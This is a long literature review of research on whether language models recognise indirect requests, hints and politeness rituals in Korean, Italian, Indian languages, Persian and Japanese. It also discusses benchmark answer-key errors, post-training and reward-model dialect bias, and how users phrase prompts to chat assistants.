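All seven Italians gave the top rating of 5 to the reading that he would like her to come and help him choose. GPT-4o gave this reading 5 and Gemini gave it 4. Llama gave it 3, and gave 5 to the reading that he wants to know whether she is working. A listener could infer the request by Searle's steps, since her availability is one of its conditions, but the question doesn't mention the shop or the suit.

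*VakyArth* covers more kinds of indirectness, including refusals and invitations. Four native speakers, one for each language, wrote 578 items in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, and the researchers tested five open-weight models with 8 to 111 billion parameters. In one Hindi item, a woman answers an invitation:

- *Dekhte hain, try karungi.*
- seeing / we are / try / I will do
- "Let's see, I'll try."

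The models predicted that a woman who had been invited meant to come, but according to the researchers, native speakers hear her reply as a polite no. An assistant keeping the guest list would count her as coming. A Tamil host who asks a departing guest *Enna avasaram?* ("What's the rush?") is urging the guest to stay, but the models took the question to be about a real emergency. They also misread a young relative at a Malayalam wedding who accepts money while saying *ithonnum vendaayirunnu* ("this wasn't necessary"), interpreting the words as a genuine refusal of the gift.

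These errors are weaker evidence for the convention account than they may seem. English speakers also say "We'll see, I'll try" when they would rather not come, "What's the rush?" to guests they want to keep, and "You shouldn't have" when accepting a present. A model that applied English conventions to Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam would have got all three right. The models either failed to connect the words with a familiar custom or would have read the phrases just as literally in English, a possibility the researchers did not test.

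One Tamil expression does depend on a local custom. As guests are leaving, a mother says:

- *Kai nenachittu ponga.*
- hand / having wet / go (polite)
- "Wet your hands and go."

She is inviting them to stay and eat. None of the five models chose that answer. Two interpreted her words as a request that the guests wash their hands. The other three, including the otherwise strongest model, Gemma-4-31B, interpreted them as telling the guests to go home and eat. Those three had evidently connected wet hands with a meal.

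### When native speakers disagree with the answer key

In one Korean item, a member of staff says "It's sold out" to customers queuing outside a restaurant. The answer key treats this as a suggestion to go to another restaurant, but all 52 Koreans and all 12 models chose "providing information". Koo and colleagues take this as a sign that factual statements are hard to recognise as requests. They contrast it with an item in which a speaker says "It's too cold" while pointing at an air conditioner, which 51 of the 52 people and 10 of the 12 models recognised as a request.

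A simpler explanation is that the key is wrong. The unanimous judgement of 52 Koreans is better evidence of what a Korean sentence means to Koreans than the opinion of the person who wrote the key. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) lists two faults that may both apply here: a "bad key", where the answer marked correct is wrong, and "construct misalignment", where an item depends on a skill that the test is not about. The customers will leave whether they hear information or a suggestion, because there is no food. Someone can therefore understand the remark and still lose the mark for not labelling it as a linguist would. By contrast, the two readings of the air conditioner item lead to different actions, because a literal listener leaves the machine on.

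The restaurant item does little harm to the comparison between people and models, since it lowers every score by the same 2.5 points on the 40 statements that ask for something. Items that split the native speakers are a bigger worry. People disagreed with the key in 28% of their answers on the 40 statements, and the average does not separate careless answers from reasonable readings that the key ruled out. The participants' age range was also narrow, and older Koreans might have read some items differently.

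Statistical checks can help find faulty questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, flagged questions that stronger models tended to get wrong and weaker ones right, along with other odd patterns. Experts who inspected the flagged questions confirmed faults in up to 84% of them. Truong and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest place to second-highest on a mathematics test after other researchers corrected it, though only about 5% of the questions had been invalid. But a question that every model misses has no pattern to analyse, so such a check would have overlooked "It's sold out". Koo and colleagues could spot it because they had also tested people.

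The Italian ratings show how a bad key could even reward a misunderstanding. In one pair, Fausto and Margherita are discussing dinner:

- *Perché non facciamo la pizza stasera?*
- why / not / we make / the pizza / this evening
- "Why don't we make pizza tonight?"

In the scenario meant to favour the literal reading, Fausto had been sure that Margherita wanted pizza, so he wants to know why they are not having it. The Italians rejected this reading, rating it 1.29 and the suggestion to make pizza 4.57. GPT-4o's and Gemini's ratings agreed with theirs, while Llama rated the literal question 5 and the suggestion 3. If Orsini and Brunato had scored the answers by their own expectations, only Llama's would have counted as correct.

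The meaning of other routine forms depended more on the situation. *Si può sapere cosa stai facendo?* literally means "May one know what you are doing?" The Italians took it as a reproach when Margherita was about to put sugar in the pasta water, and as a real question when there was a good smell from the kitchen. All three models made the same distinction, although in the first scenario Llama also gave the top rating to the irrelevant reading that Fausto was offering to help with the cooking. Routine forms therefore range from expressions that nearly always carry the indirect meaning to ones that carry it only in the right situation.

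The answer key of *VakyArth* is harder to check because the researchers did not measure a native-speaker baseline. Native speakers rated the models' translations, but nobody outside the team seems to have answered the questions. The whole team reviewed every item but included only one native speaker of each language. At least one answer is open to dispute. In a Punjabi item, an angry father tells his son Raj that he has told him 100 times not to play ball in the house. The models had to decide whether this implies that the father had said so 99 times before. The key marks this as contradicting the passage because "100 times" is an exaggeration. But an exaggeration leaves the true number open, so "neutral", the answer given by the model Sarvam-105B, is at least as defensible.

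### Which way the errors lean

Most of the errors in these tests are literal readings. In the Korean test, 11 of the 12 models (all but Opus) did worse on indirect items than on direct ones, by 32 points on average, while native speakers did 5 points better on the indirect ones. *VakyArth* examined multiple-choice questions in which one of the three wrong options was clearly the literal reading. When models got these questions wrong, they chose the literal option 59.1% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random.

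Random choice is a weak standard of comparison, though, because the literal options were tempting. They were also tempting in the test by Cao and colleagues, where 60% of native speakers' errors on one English task were literal. Without data on native speakers' errors on the Indian items, we can conclude from the 59.1% that the models' mistakes were not random, but not that models are more literal than people.

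In a second *VakyArth* format, models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the correct answer was "contradiction", the models chose "it follows" in 53.8% of cases and the correct answer in only 23.1%. The researchers interpret this as a default to the literal reading, but the models may instead have favoured "it follows" whatever the sentence meant. Separating the two explanations would require items in which the literal reading leads to an answer other than "it follows".

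There is also evidence that models find indirect meanings that the speaker did not intend. In Korean, Opus did this about as often as it missed an indirect meaning. In Italian, Gemini leaned towards the indirect reading even when the situation favoured the literal one. In a Punjabi item, an aunt tells a younger relative that he looks thin, which is a conventional way to show concern. Llama agreed that she was mocking his health, while the other four models gave noncommittal answers. The tendency may be weaker in newer models. In Brglez and Vintar's Slovene test, GPT-5 interpreted 97% of the literal remarks correctly, compared with 95% for native speakers. But these items were adapted, and the literal remarks may not have resembled hints as closely as the Korean ones did.

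With idioms, models lean more consistently in the opposite direction, toward the figurative meaning. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tested idioms from 18 languages in both figurative and literal contexts. Models had persistent trouble with the literal uses. An example of this kind of error would be taking "he kicked the bucket" to mean that a man died when the context shows that he struck a bucket with his foot.

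Models may make both kinds of error because they fall back on the most common use of a phrase when they don't give enough weight to the situation. A well-known idiom or "Why don't we ...?" is most often used indirectly, while "It's nice outside" or "Are you at work tomorrow morning?" is most often meant literally. A model that relied on the most common use would therefore miss hints and also find indirect meanings in set phrases that are meant literally. This remains a guess, because none of these tests measured how often each phrase is used in each way, but it would account for the results in Korean and Italian without assuming that models think in English.

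### Why the scores do not rank the languages

*VakyArth* tested the same five models in four languages, so it seems possible to rank the languages by score. The table shows the models' multiple-choice scores for speech acts, the category that includes requests, offers, refusals and warnings. The last two rows are averages calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Hindi | Malayalam | Punjabi | Tamil |
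|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Command-A-111B | 100% | 89% | 78% | 44% |
| Sarvam-105B | 100% | 78% | 67% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 78% | 78% | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 56% | 33% | 44% |
| Average, multiple choice | 98% | 80% | 71% | 51% |
| Average, "does it follow?" | 58% | 56% | 33% | 46% |

Each language has too few questions to establish that models understand requests almost perfectly in Hindi and only half the time in Tamil. The Hindi scores are multiples of a tenth and the others are multiples of a ninth, so there must be ten Hindi questions and nine in each of the other languages. A score of 44% is four out of nine, and the model's true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 73%. Gemma-4-31B missed only one of the 37 questions across the four languages, so its results show no meaningful gap between them.

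The ranking of the languages also depends on the test format. Tamil comes last in multiple choice, but Punjabi comes last when models have to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Malayalam is 18 points behind Hindi in the first format and only 2 points behind in the second. If the scores reflected how well the models understand each language, the ranking should be more stable across formats.

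Different people wrote the items in each language, so some tests may have harder questions than others. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024 and the only one in all three tests, got a perfect score on Hindi speech acts but recognised only 26% of Korean statements that ask for something. It is much more likely that the Hindi questions were easy than that the model understands Hindi speech acts perfectly. Native speakers' scores would show whether some tests were harder, but they exist only for Korean and Italian. Those two sets of scores are not comparable, because Koreans chose one answer out of four, while Italians rated every answer.

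The script also affects accuracy. The main *VakyArth* results come from text in Latin letters, because many people in India type their languages that way. When the researchers repeated all the multiple-choice questions in each language's own script, average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 76.5%. The effect varied widely across models and languages. Command-A gained 17.8 points in Tamil and nothing in Hindi, while Qwen3-32B gained 23 points in Malayalam and did slightly worse in Punjabi. Some of Command-A's trouble with Tamil may therefore come from the Latin spelling. Both scripts matter to users, since a Tamil speaker may write to a friend in Latin letters and to an office in Tamil script.

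Larger tests do not remove these problems. *MultiLoKo* (2025) has 500 questions about local knowledge in each of 31 languages. For some languages, a model's score differed by up to 22 points depending on whether the questions were written locally or translated from English. Before comparing countries, psychologists routinely check whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in every language, but Dhar and colleagues knew of no systematic use of such checks on language model tests.

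Even a reliable ranking of these five models would reveal little about the most capable assistants. *VakyArth* included none of the leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The newest model in the Korean test dates from spring 2024, and the Italian test used models of the same generation.

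## Whether language data, scale or training explains the failures

Tests in a single language show which remarks models misread, but not why. To find the cause, researchers have to vary the prompt language, the model's size, the amount of training text in a language, or the post-training, one at a time. Some of the most useful comparisons come from Persian etiquette and Japanese investor meetings. In both, a listener who takes the words literally will often misunderstand the speaker, though neither is strictly about indirect requests.

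### Persian ritual politeness

A taxi driver in Iran may end a ride by saying "Be my guest this time." A foreigner might thank him and get out, but an Iranian takes the offer as a courtesy and insists on paying. This ritual politeness, called *taarof*, also includes declining food before accepting it, playing down compliments and offering the better seat to someone senior. Someone who accepts the free ride takes the driver too literally, though he made an offer rather than a request.

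Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested models on taarof with TaarofBench, a set of 450 short role-play scenarios. They wrote 150 from academic descriptions of the custom and had GPT-4 produce two variations of each. Five native speakers reviewed the scenarios. In 70% of them, etiquette calls for taarof. For example, a boss who gets up to pour himself coffee asks an employee, "Do you want some coffee?", and the employee should decline at first. In the other 30%, taarof would be a mistake. For example, if an employee brings a traditional drink from her own culture to a meeting and offers it to the CEO, refusing could seem disrespectful.

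Each model played one of the characters and wrote the next line, and GPT-4 judged whether the line did what etiquette required. GPT-4 agreed with human judges on 94% of the 50 replies checked. All five models date from 2024. The main prompts were in English, with Iran given as the setting. Three groups of 11 people also responded to 30 of the scenarios.

| | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
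|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers (raised abroad in Persian-speaking families) | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as the non-Iranians and failed in a similar way. A politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of them met Persian expectations. The convention account predicts this kind of failure, in which a model follows the manners of the wrong country. The high scores in the last column are weaker evidence of skill, because a model that accepted every offer would do well there even if it had learned nothing about taarof.

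Requests and compliments were the two hardest topics. But the request scenarios test whether a model holds back its own request, not whether it recognises someone else's. In one, the host of a dinner party tells a neighbour, "If there's something else you'd like to have, don't hesitate to tell me." Under taarof, the neighbour should still hold back, but Llama 3, answering as the neighbour, said it had been hoping to taste the kebabs. This failure doesn't show whether Llama 3 would notice a guest hinting that they wanted kebabs.

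The whole test measures behaviour as well as understanding. In 44% of the cases the model has to start the ritual itself, so there is no ritual offer to interpret. When there is an offer, a model might know that the driver expects his fare and still accept a free ride, because its post-training taught it to give plain answers. A model can also give the right reply for the wrong reason. GPT-4o met expectations in 43.6% of scenarios when the other person was a woman and 30.9% when he was a man, although the etiquette was the same, and some of its replies said that men should pay.

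### The same scenarios in Persian

When Gohari Sadr and colleagues translated the scenarios into Persian, every model did better where taarof was expected. DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6%. GPT-4o gained 33 points, Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 25, Llama 3 gained 13, and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra Persian training, gained 11.

DeepSeek V3 cannot have learned Persian etiquette between prompts, so it must already have had much of the knowledge it failed to use when prompted in English, even though the English prompt mentioned Iran. Deleting "in Iran" from that prompt barely changed the scores of the three larger models, but it lowered Llama 3's by 12 points and Dorna's by 5. The larger models' responses apparently depended on the language of the conversation and very little on its location.

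*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) attributes the poor taarof scores to training data that comes mostly from other languages. That can't be the whole explanation, because a shortage of Persian text should hurt a model more in Persian than in English, yet the models' English habits weakened considerably when the conversation was in Persian. This result also fits poorly with a strong version of the convention account, in which models apply English habits in every language. It fits better with a milder version, in which models associate each language with its own conventions, though English ones may still affect how they respond in other languages.

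Native speakers reached 81.8% in the standard condition, which used English, so the wording left enough clues for someone who knew the custom. Translation into English may still have made the scenarios harder by removing set phrases that mark an offer as ritual. A more serious worry is that the gains come from scenarios where taarof was the right answer, so a model that simply refused more offers in Persian would have improved too.

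The best prompt may also depend on the task. On questions about local culture, *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models did better with an English prompt that named the culture than with a local-language prompt that didn't. Adding a culturally relevant word before the local-language question closed much of the gap. Naming a country may be enough to retrieve a fact about it without changing how the model behaves in a conversation. Answers also became more stereotyped when the prompt named the culture.

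### Teaching a model the ritual

Gohari Sadr and colleagues also tried to teach taarof to Llama 3 8B. They trained it on 345 scenarios and tested it on the other 105, keeping all variations of a scenario on the same side of the split. They compared three methods. The lightest was to put 12 worked examples in the prompt. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good replies. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it sees a good and a bad reply to the same scenario and adjusts its probabilities to reduce

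loss = −log *σ*( *β* [ log( *p*(good) / *p*₀(good) ) − log( *p*(bad) / *p*₀(bad) ) ] )

where *p* is the probability that the model now gives a reply, *p*₀ is the probability it gave before training, *β* controls how far it may drift, and *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*). The loss falls when the good reply becomes more likely relative to the bad one. This suits taarof because the bad replies are fluent and friendly. Supervised fine-tuning never tells the model that "Thanks, I'd love some" is wrong.

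The percentages imply that the test set had 78 scenarios that called for taarof and 27 that did not.

| Llama 3 8B | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| 12 examples in the prompt | 57.6% | not reported |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| DPO | 79.5% | 70.4% |

With supervised fine-tuning, the model got only one more of the 78 scenarios right than it did with worked examples. The fine-tuned model had scored 93.5% on its training scenarios, so it had memorised much of its training data. DPO brought the model close to the native speakers. The DPO model also improved where taarof was out of place, so it hadn't just learned to refuse everything, although the improvement there was only two scenarios.

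I would not conclude that the model now understands taarof as well as an Iranian does.

GPT-4 wrote some of the training replies and then judged the test, so the model may partly have learned to produce replies that GPT-4 accepts. In one example, a friend offers to pay for popcorn at a cinema, and the trained model insists on paying because she is "a guest in our home". GPT-4 accepted this reply, which uses the right formula even though they are not at home.

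The training examples and the test were both in English. The model therefore learned the custom without reading more Persian, which supports the convention account, but only for conversations in English. This kind of training need not make a model worse at other tasks. *PragReST* (2026) trained two Qwen3 models to reason about implied meaning. On a test of general knowledge, one fell from 71.6% to 70.7% and the other rose from 72.9% to 75.1%, while their mathematics scores barely changed.

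### More text in the language

If the coverage account is right, training a model on more Persian text should improve its handling of Persian customs. But Dorna, a Llama model further trained on Persian, scored no higher on taarof than the original model.

*Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) similarly compares Llama 3.1 8B with its Persian-adapted version, Dorna2. It uses two scenes for each of 81 Persian concepts, including taarof. In one scene people follow the custom, and in the other they break it in a way that would seem normal elsewhere. For instance, an elderly aunt enters the room, and her relatives either stand up or greet her warmly from their seats. The model has to identify whether they followed Persian tradition.

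| | Llama 3.1 8B | Dorna2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted scenes that follow the custom | 63% | 91% |
| Rejected scenes that break it | 73% | 30% |
| Questions about facts | 80% | 73% |
| Questions that apply a custom to a new situation | 53% | 54% |

Sakhaeirad and colleagues conclude that the Persian training destroyed the model's critical reasoning, but a signal detection analysis suggests less damage. If "yes" means accepting a scene, sensitivity (*d′*) is 0.94 for Llama and 0.82 for Dorna2, so the two models were about equally good at telling the scenes apart. Response bias (*c*) changed much more, from 0.14 to −0.93, which means that Dorna2 answered yes far more readily. Sakhaeirad and colleagues suspect that Persian texts mostly mention customs approvingly, which would explain the change, but they did not test this.

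Either way, the extra Persian text did not make the model better at judging situations. Models that specialise in Korean or Indian languages have had similarly mixed results. The Korean open models that Kim and colleagues tested gained little on hints, and the general-purpose Gemma beat the Indian model Sarvam in *VakyArth*. Most of these models are small, though, and adding text to a finished model differs from including it from the start. The original mix of training data may explain the Chinese results of Cao and colleagues, who note that only about 8% of Llama 3's training data was multilingual, while DeepSeek's developers heavily emphasised Chinese.

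### What Japanese companies tell investors

*Ebisu* includes a task based on answers that four Japanese companies gave to investors. Two finance experts graded 94 answers on a five-point scale, from strong commitment (+2) through neutral (0) to strong refusal (−2). The researchers then asked 22 models to grade the same answers on this scale. Random guessing would score 20%.

| Model | Correct grades |
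|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.3 Swallow 70B (adapted to Japanese) | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.4% |
| GPT-5 | 55.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 38.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 19.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 18.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.8% |
| GPT-4o | 3.2% |

The Qwen3 results are only weak evidence that scale explains the failures. The largest model beat the smallest by 33 points, but nearly all the gain came between the two largest models, and the three smaller models all scored below chance. The older Qwen2.5 32B also got twice as many right as the Qwen3 model of the same size. GPT-4o's three correct answers out of 94 are more likely due to a fault in the format of the answers than to weak Japanese, since guessing alone would give about 19. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored exactly zero on the benchmark's other task, extracting financial terms, which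 suggests the same kind of problem.

*Ebisu* concludes that adapting a model to Japanese does not reliably help. Swallow, the Japanese version of Llama, has a lower average score than the original across both tasks. On the investors' questions alone, it gets three more answers right, a difference too small to mean much. The comparison between Qwen-14B and its Japanese version, nekomata-14b, is even less informative, because they got only six and two answers right. These results don't show whether Japanese training helps, hurts or does nothing.

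The researchers also report that models trained mainly on English gave higher commitment grades than their Japanese counterparts (an average of 0.98 for Llama 3.3 and 0.84 for Swallow). They infer that the English-centred models mistake polite refusals for agreement. The convention account predicts this error, which would be serious for an investor. But a higher average is a bias only if it exceeds the experts' average, and comparing two models does not establish that.

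Some of the grades would be hard for anyone to guess. The experts' guidelines give this sentence as an example of a weak refusal (−1):

- *Genjiten de wa haitō hōshin o henkō suru kangae wa arimasen.*
- at present / dividend policy / change / intention / there is not
- "At present we have no intention of changing our dividend policy."

Yet the guidelines list "no intention of changing the policy", without "at present", as a sign of strong commitment (+2) when it answers a question about policy. This makes sense because refusing to change a policy means committing to keep it. But the models saw only the names of the five grades, while the experts had detailed rules, so the experts' close agreement with each other (Cohen's *κ* = 0.88, where 1 is perfect) is not a fair native-speaker baseline.

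A smaller Japanese study adds little. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (Braun, 2026) looked for signs of politeness inside one model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 56 items for each feature. A simple classifier detected indirect refusal in the model's internal activity with 95% accuracy, but the model's preferred reply changed with the situation only 43% of the time. Braun blames the items, in which the indirect replies were longer than the direct ones. The study also made no comparison with English.

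### What post-training adds

In the early 2020s, models seemed to get their grasp of implied meaning from post-training. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested models on 600 short exchanges. In one, Esther asks Juan, "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and he answers, "I have to work." A model passed if it gave "which means no" a higher probability than "which means yes". People got 86% right. Base models, which have learned from raw text but had no post-training, got between 51% and 61%, and guessing would give 50%.

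Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, helped only in some forms. Models trained with one instruction written for a whole dataset did no better than base models. Most of those trained with a separate instruction for each example scored above 70%, and GPT-4 reached 82%. Ruis and colleagues concluded that training on raw text alone had not yet produced the ability. But OpenAI had not published how it trained its models, so the researchers could not tell which stage was responsible.

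*The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* repeated the test with newer base models and got much better results. The three OLMo-2 base models scored between 71% and 76%, and even a Qwen3 base model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 64%, more than GPT-3 with 175 billion. The questions were public by 2020, so they could be in the newer models' training data and may account for some of the improvement. Still, models now seem to gain much of this ability before post-training.

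The study's main experiment followed models through base training, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Each item gave two possible replies to the same remark, and the model had to explain what a speaker would mean by one of them and why the speaker might prefer it to the other. GPT-4.1 compared the explanations with reference answers. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6 out of 10, and models after DPO generally scored 8 or more. In direct comparisons, the DPO version of OLMo-2 7B beat the base version 89% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning improved results less consistently, and the fine-tuned OLMo-2 32B lost to its base version in 57% of comparisons.

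Post-training also teaches models to write clear explanations, so some of these wins may reflect better writing rather than better understanding. The human raters agreed fairly well with GPT-4.1, but they could have preferred the clearer writing too. The yes-or-no test avoids this problem because the model writes nothing.

All the items were in English, so the results leave open the most important question for the convention account, which is whether a base model interprets Korean or Persian remarks by local conventions and then stops doing so after post-training. If so, the base model might be less fluent than the finished assistant but closer to native speakers in which remarks it interprets as requests.

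### Post-training and other Englishes

Comparing speakers of different varieties of English partly tests the role of post-training, because post-training in English should suit some varieties better than others. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* used recordings of Americans, Indians and Nigerians playing a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. The researchers kept only games in which the human guesser got the word, then gave a model the transcript up to the correct guess.

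Before post-training, the models guessed about 5% to 8% of the words, with a gap of about one percentage point between the groups. Afterwards the gap was as large as 17.1 points. For OpenChat, a model built on Mistral 7B, supervised fine-tuning added 36 points for American players, 28 for Nigerians and 20 for Indians. Preference tuning, the later stage that includes DPO, had much less effect.

Post-training did not necessarily create the inequality. A model that can hardly play the game will do badly with every group, which can hide a gap between them. Mistral may already have understood American players better but been unable to use that understanding until it learned to follow instructions. Post-training helped every group in the comparison, though it helped Americans most. Guessing a word from hints is also only loosely related to recognising a request, even though the researchers call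 the secret word the speaker's "intent".

The mix of languages in the fine-tuning data also mattered. Zephyr, whose data was 99.9% English, got worse at finding answers in passages in six of nine languages, while models with more varied data improved in most of them. This extends the coverage account to post-training, since a developer could make a model worse at Bengali just by leaving Bengali out of the fine-tuning data, without teaching it any English conventions.

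Later work has examined reward models, the programs that steer preference tuning by predicting which reply people would prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that when a user wrote in African American Language, reward models preferred replies in White Mainstream English to replies in the user's own variety. *The Dialect Tax* (2026), however, found that every reward model's preferred dialect changed with the type of task. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) cites evidence that reward models are also weaker outside English. These findings concern how a model replies, but they show how preference tuning could lead a model to apply one community's habits to all users.

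### Telling the two accounts apart

On balance, the evidence favours a mixture of causes. The Persian prompts show that a model can know a custom and still fail to use it, which a lack of knowledge cannot explain. Model size and training data clearly affect how well models infer what people mean in English, and there is no reason to think other languages are different. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to missed requests.

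A study of cultural knowledge shows how one might begin. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, gave about 80 models multiple-choice questions in English and 13 other languages, including Persian, Japanese and Korean. Some questions were general, and others required local knowledge. They estimated each model's ability with the same kind of formula that Dhar and colleagues used, and calculated

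general gap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on general questions

local gap = the same difference, on local questions

knowledge gap = local gap − general gap

The general gap reflects how well the model handles the language. Subtracting it should leave the knowledge gap, which is any extra advantage of asking about a culture in its own language. The general gap averaged −0.79, enough to lower a 73% chance of a correct answer in English to 55%. The knowledge gap was positive in 98% of cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often know more about a culture in its own language but that weak language skills hide it. PersianMind, a model adapted to Persian, had a smaller language deficit than general models but no larger knowledge advantage.

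However, translation may have inflated the knowledge gap, because the general questions were translated from English and the local ones into English. If translation lowers ability by *t*, the general gap is too low by *t* and the local gap too high by *t*, so the knowledge gap is too high by 2*t*. The knowledge gap averaged about 0.75, so a *t* of 0.38 would be enough to produce all of it. Native speakers discarded poor English translations, which should have kept *t* down. Translation cannot explain why Chinese-made models had a knowledge gap of 1.44 in Chinese, against 0.74 for other models, since all the models were given the same questions.

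The same subtraction would work for requests. Plain questions about a dialogue would be the general set, and questions about what the speaker wants would be the local set. If researchers wrote half of each set in each language and compared the model with native speakers, any gap left after the subtraction would suggest that the model has trouble with requests rather than with Persian.

To find the cause of that trouble, researchers would have to control the training. They could make four versions of one base model, two with a large amount of additional Persian text in their training and two without. Within each pair, one version would be trained on the preferences of Persian speakers and the other on those of English speakers judging translations of the same replies. The researchers would then test all four on the same set of requests and innocent remarks.

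If the convention account is right, the choice of raters will matter most, and it will change how the models interpret requests without changing their answers to plain questions. If the coverage account is right, the extra text will matter most and will improve both. An easier first step would be to test existing models whose developers have published every training stage, such as the Tülu versions of Llama 3.1, on requests that native speakers wrote. If the base version interpreted Persian hints more like Iranians do than the finished assistant did, that would suggest post-training is the cause.

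## How people word requests to AI assistants

Cultural differences in how indirectly people make requests may shrink when the listener is an AI assistant. Nearly all the research on requests records people asking other people, and politeness theory explains their indirectness as concern for the listener's face, meaning the listener's self-image and wish not to be imposed on. An assistant has no self-image to protect, and few users worry about imposing on it. If Persian speakers don't hint to an assistant, teaching it to recognise Persian hints will help them very little.

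Some habits have little to do with face, though. A Hebrew speaker may type an *efshar* question to an assistant simply because that is a normal way to ask for things. A Korean speaker who writes a full sentence has to pick a verb ending, whatever she thinks of the assistant. *Beonyeokhae jwo* and *Beonyeokhae juseyo* both mean "Translate it for me", but the first is for a friend and the second for a stranger. She can avoid the choice only by typing a fragment such as *beonyeok*, "translation". Only data can show how much of their usual wording people keep with assistants, and most of the existing data is in English.

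### What ChatGPT users type

Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share publicly. Two language models labelled the prompts, and the researchers checked the labels and corrected errors. About 98% of the prompts in each year contained a request. The table shows the forms these requests took, with the shares recalculated so that all rows have the same base. A few prompts count twice because they combine a question with a command.

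| Form | Example | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | "Translate the song." | 34.1% | 28.0% |
| Question asking for information | "Who wrote this song?" | 32.3% | 31.4% |
| Statement | "I need this song translated." | 17.6% | 19.8% |
| Question asking for a task | "Can you translate this song?" | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Fragment | "translate song" | 4.3% | 9.0% |
| Pasted text with no instruction | the lyrics alone | 3.9% | 7.6% |

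Šekrst and Karlić call the last four forms indirect, and by that definition indirect prompts rose from 34.3% to 41.7%. All of the growth came from fragments and pasted text, which rose from 8% to 17% combined. Statements and "Can you ...?" questions, the forms that Searle wrote about, went from 26% to 25%. Users have become briefer, but not more indirect in the sense that matters for hints.

The decline of "Can you ...?" supports the objection. Among prompts that asked for a task, the share with this wording fell from about 13% to 8%, whereas conventionally indirect requests were the most common type in every language of the CCSARP. The two findings are not strictly comparable, because the CCSARP asked people to imagine favours such as borrowing lecture notes. Politeness markers also fell, from 16.2% to 10.9% of requests, but the label covered "could you" and "would you" as well as "please"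 and "thank you", so the two declines partly overlap.

The largest change was that fewer prompts named the action the user wanted. Among prompts that asked for a task, the share that named it fell from 62.9% in 2023 to 48.0% in 2025. A user who writes "Below is my essay" leaves the model to work out whether to correct it, grade it or comment on it. Some of these prompts were follow-ups such as "Try again", which rely on the earlier conversation, but the share also fell among opening prompts, from 67.6% to 55.4%. Šekrst and Karlić conclude that people now trust the model to infer what they want. However, the model does not need to know a user's rank or customs to infer that someone who pastes in broken code probably wants it fixed, whether she is in Seoul or Sydney.

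The two samples may also contain different kinds of people, since ChatGPT gained many users between 2023 and 2025, and people probably share conversations that went well or were funny. Professional users seem to be moving the other way, towards long prompts with detailed instructions and worked examples. Šekrst and Karlić found this in a preliminary sample from online communities that discuss prompt writing, but they report no figures for it, and prompts posted for strangers to reuse have to be explicit.

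A smaller study shows how much speakers of one language can differ. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026) analysed 30 conversations in which British and American participants followed a recipe with help from a chat assistant secretly played by a person. Statistical clustering placed 16 of the 30 in a "hyper-efficient" group, who tended to type "next" and rarely thanked the assistant. Another seven were polite and engaged, six asked many questions but were less effusive, and one was so polite that they formed their own cluster.

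The polite participants did hint. Instead of "next", they wrote sentences such as "I think i'm ready to move to the next step", and an assistant that took this literally could reply with only "Great!" So the objection fits about half of this small group, but a model that missed hints would fail the other half.

*Vibe to Code* suggests that professionals sometimes word requests vaguely on purpose. Its five Japanese designers, who had between 11 and 20 years of experience, thought aloud while they worked. Some progressed from impressions such as "modern feel" to exact specifications such as "16px padding", then deliberately returned to vague wording to see what the tool would produce. The designers also moved from instructing the tool to consulting it. A model that treated their vagueness as a failure to be specific would have misunderstood them. However, a request for a "modern feel" is still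 direct, even though it is vague.

### Talking to a machine and to a person

These studies recorded how people talk to an assistant but not how the same people talk to each other. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared messages that customers sent to human agents with messages to a chatbot. A language model scored each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to humans scored 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar, but there was no significant difference in how clearly they stated the request (*p* = .40). One reason may be that people contacting customer service already say what they want, whoever answers.

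Other habits seem to survive the change of listener. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, examined ChatGPT conversations in English, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Turkish and Chinese, and measured how far each side picked up the other's words:

convergence = *P*(reply has the feature, given that the previous message had it) − *P*(reply has the feature)

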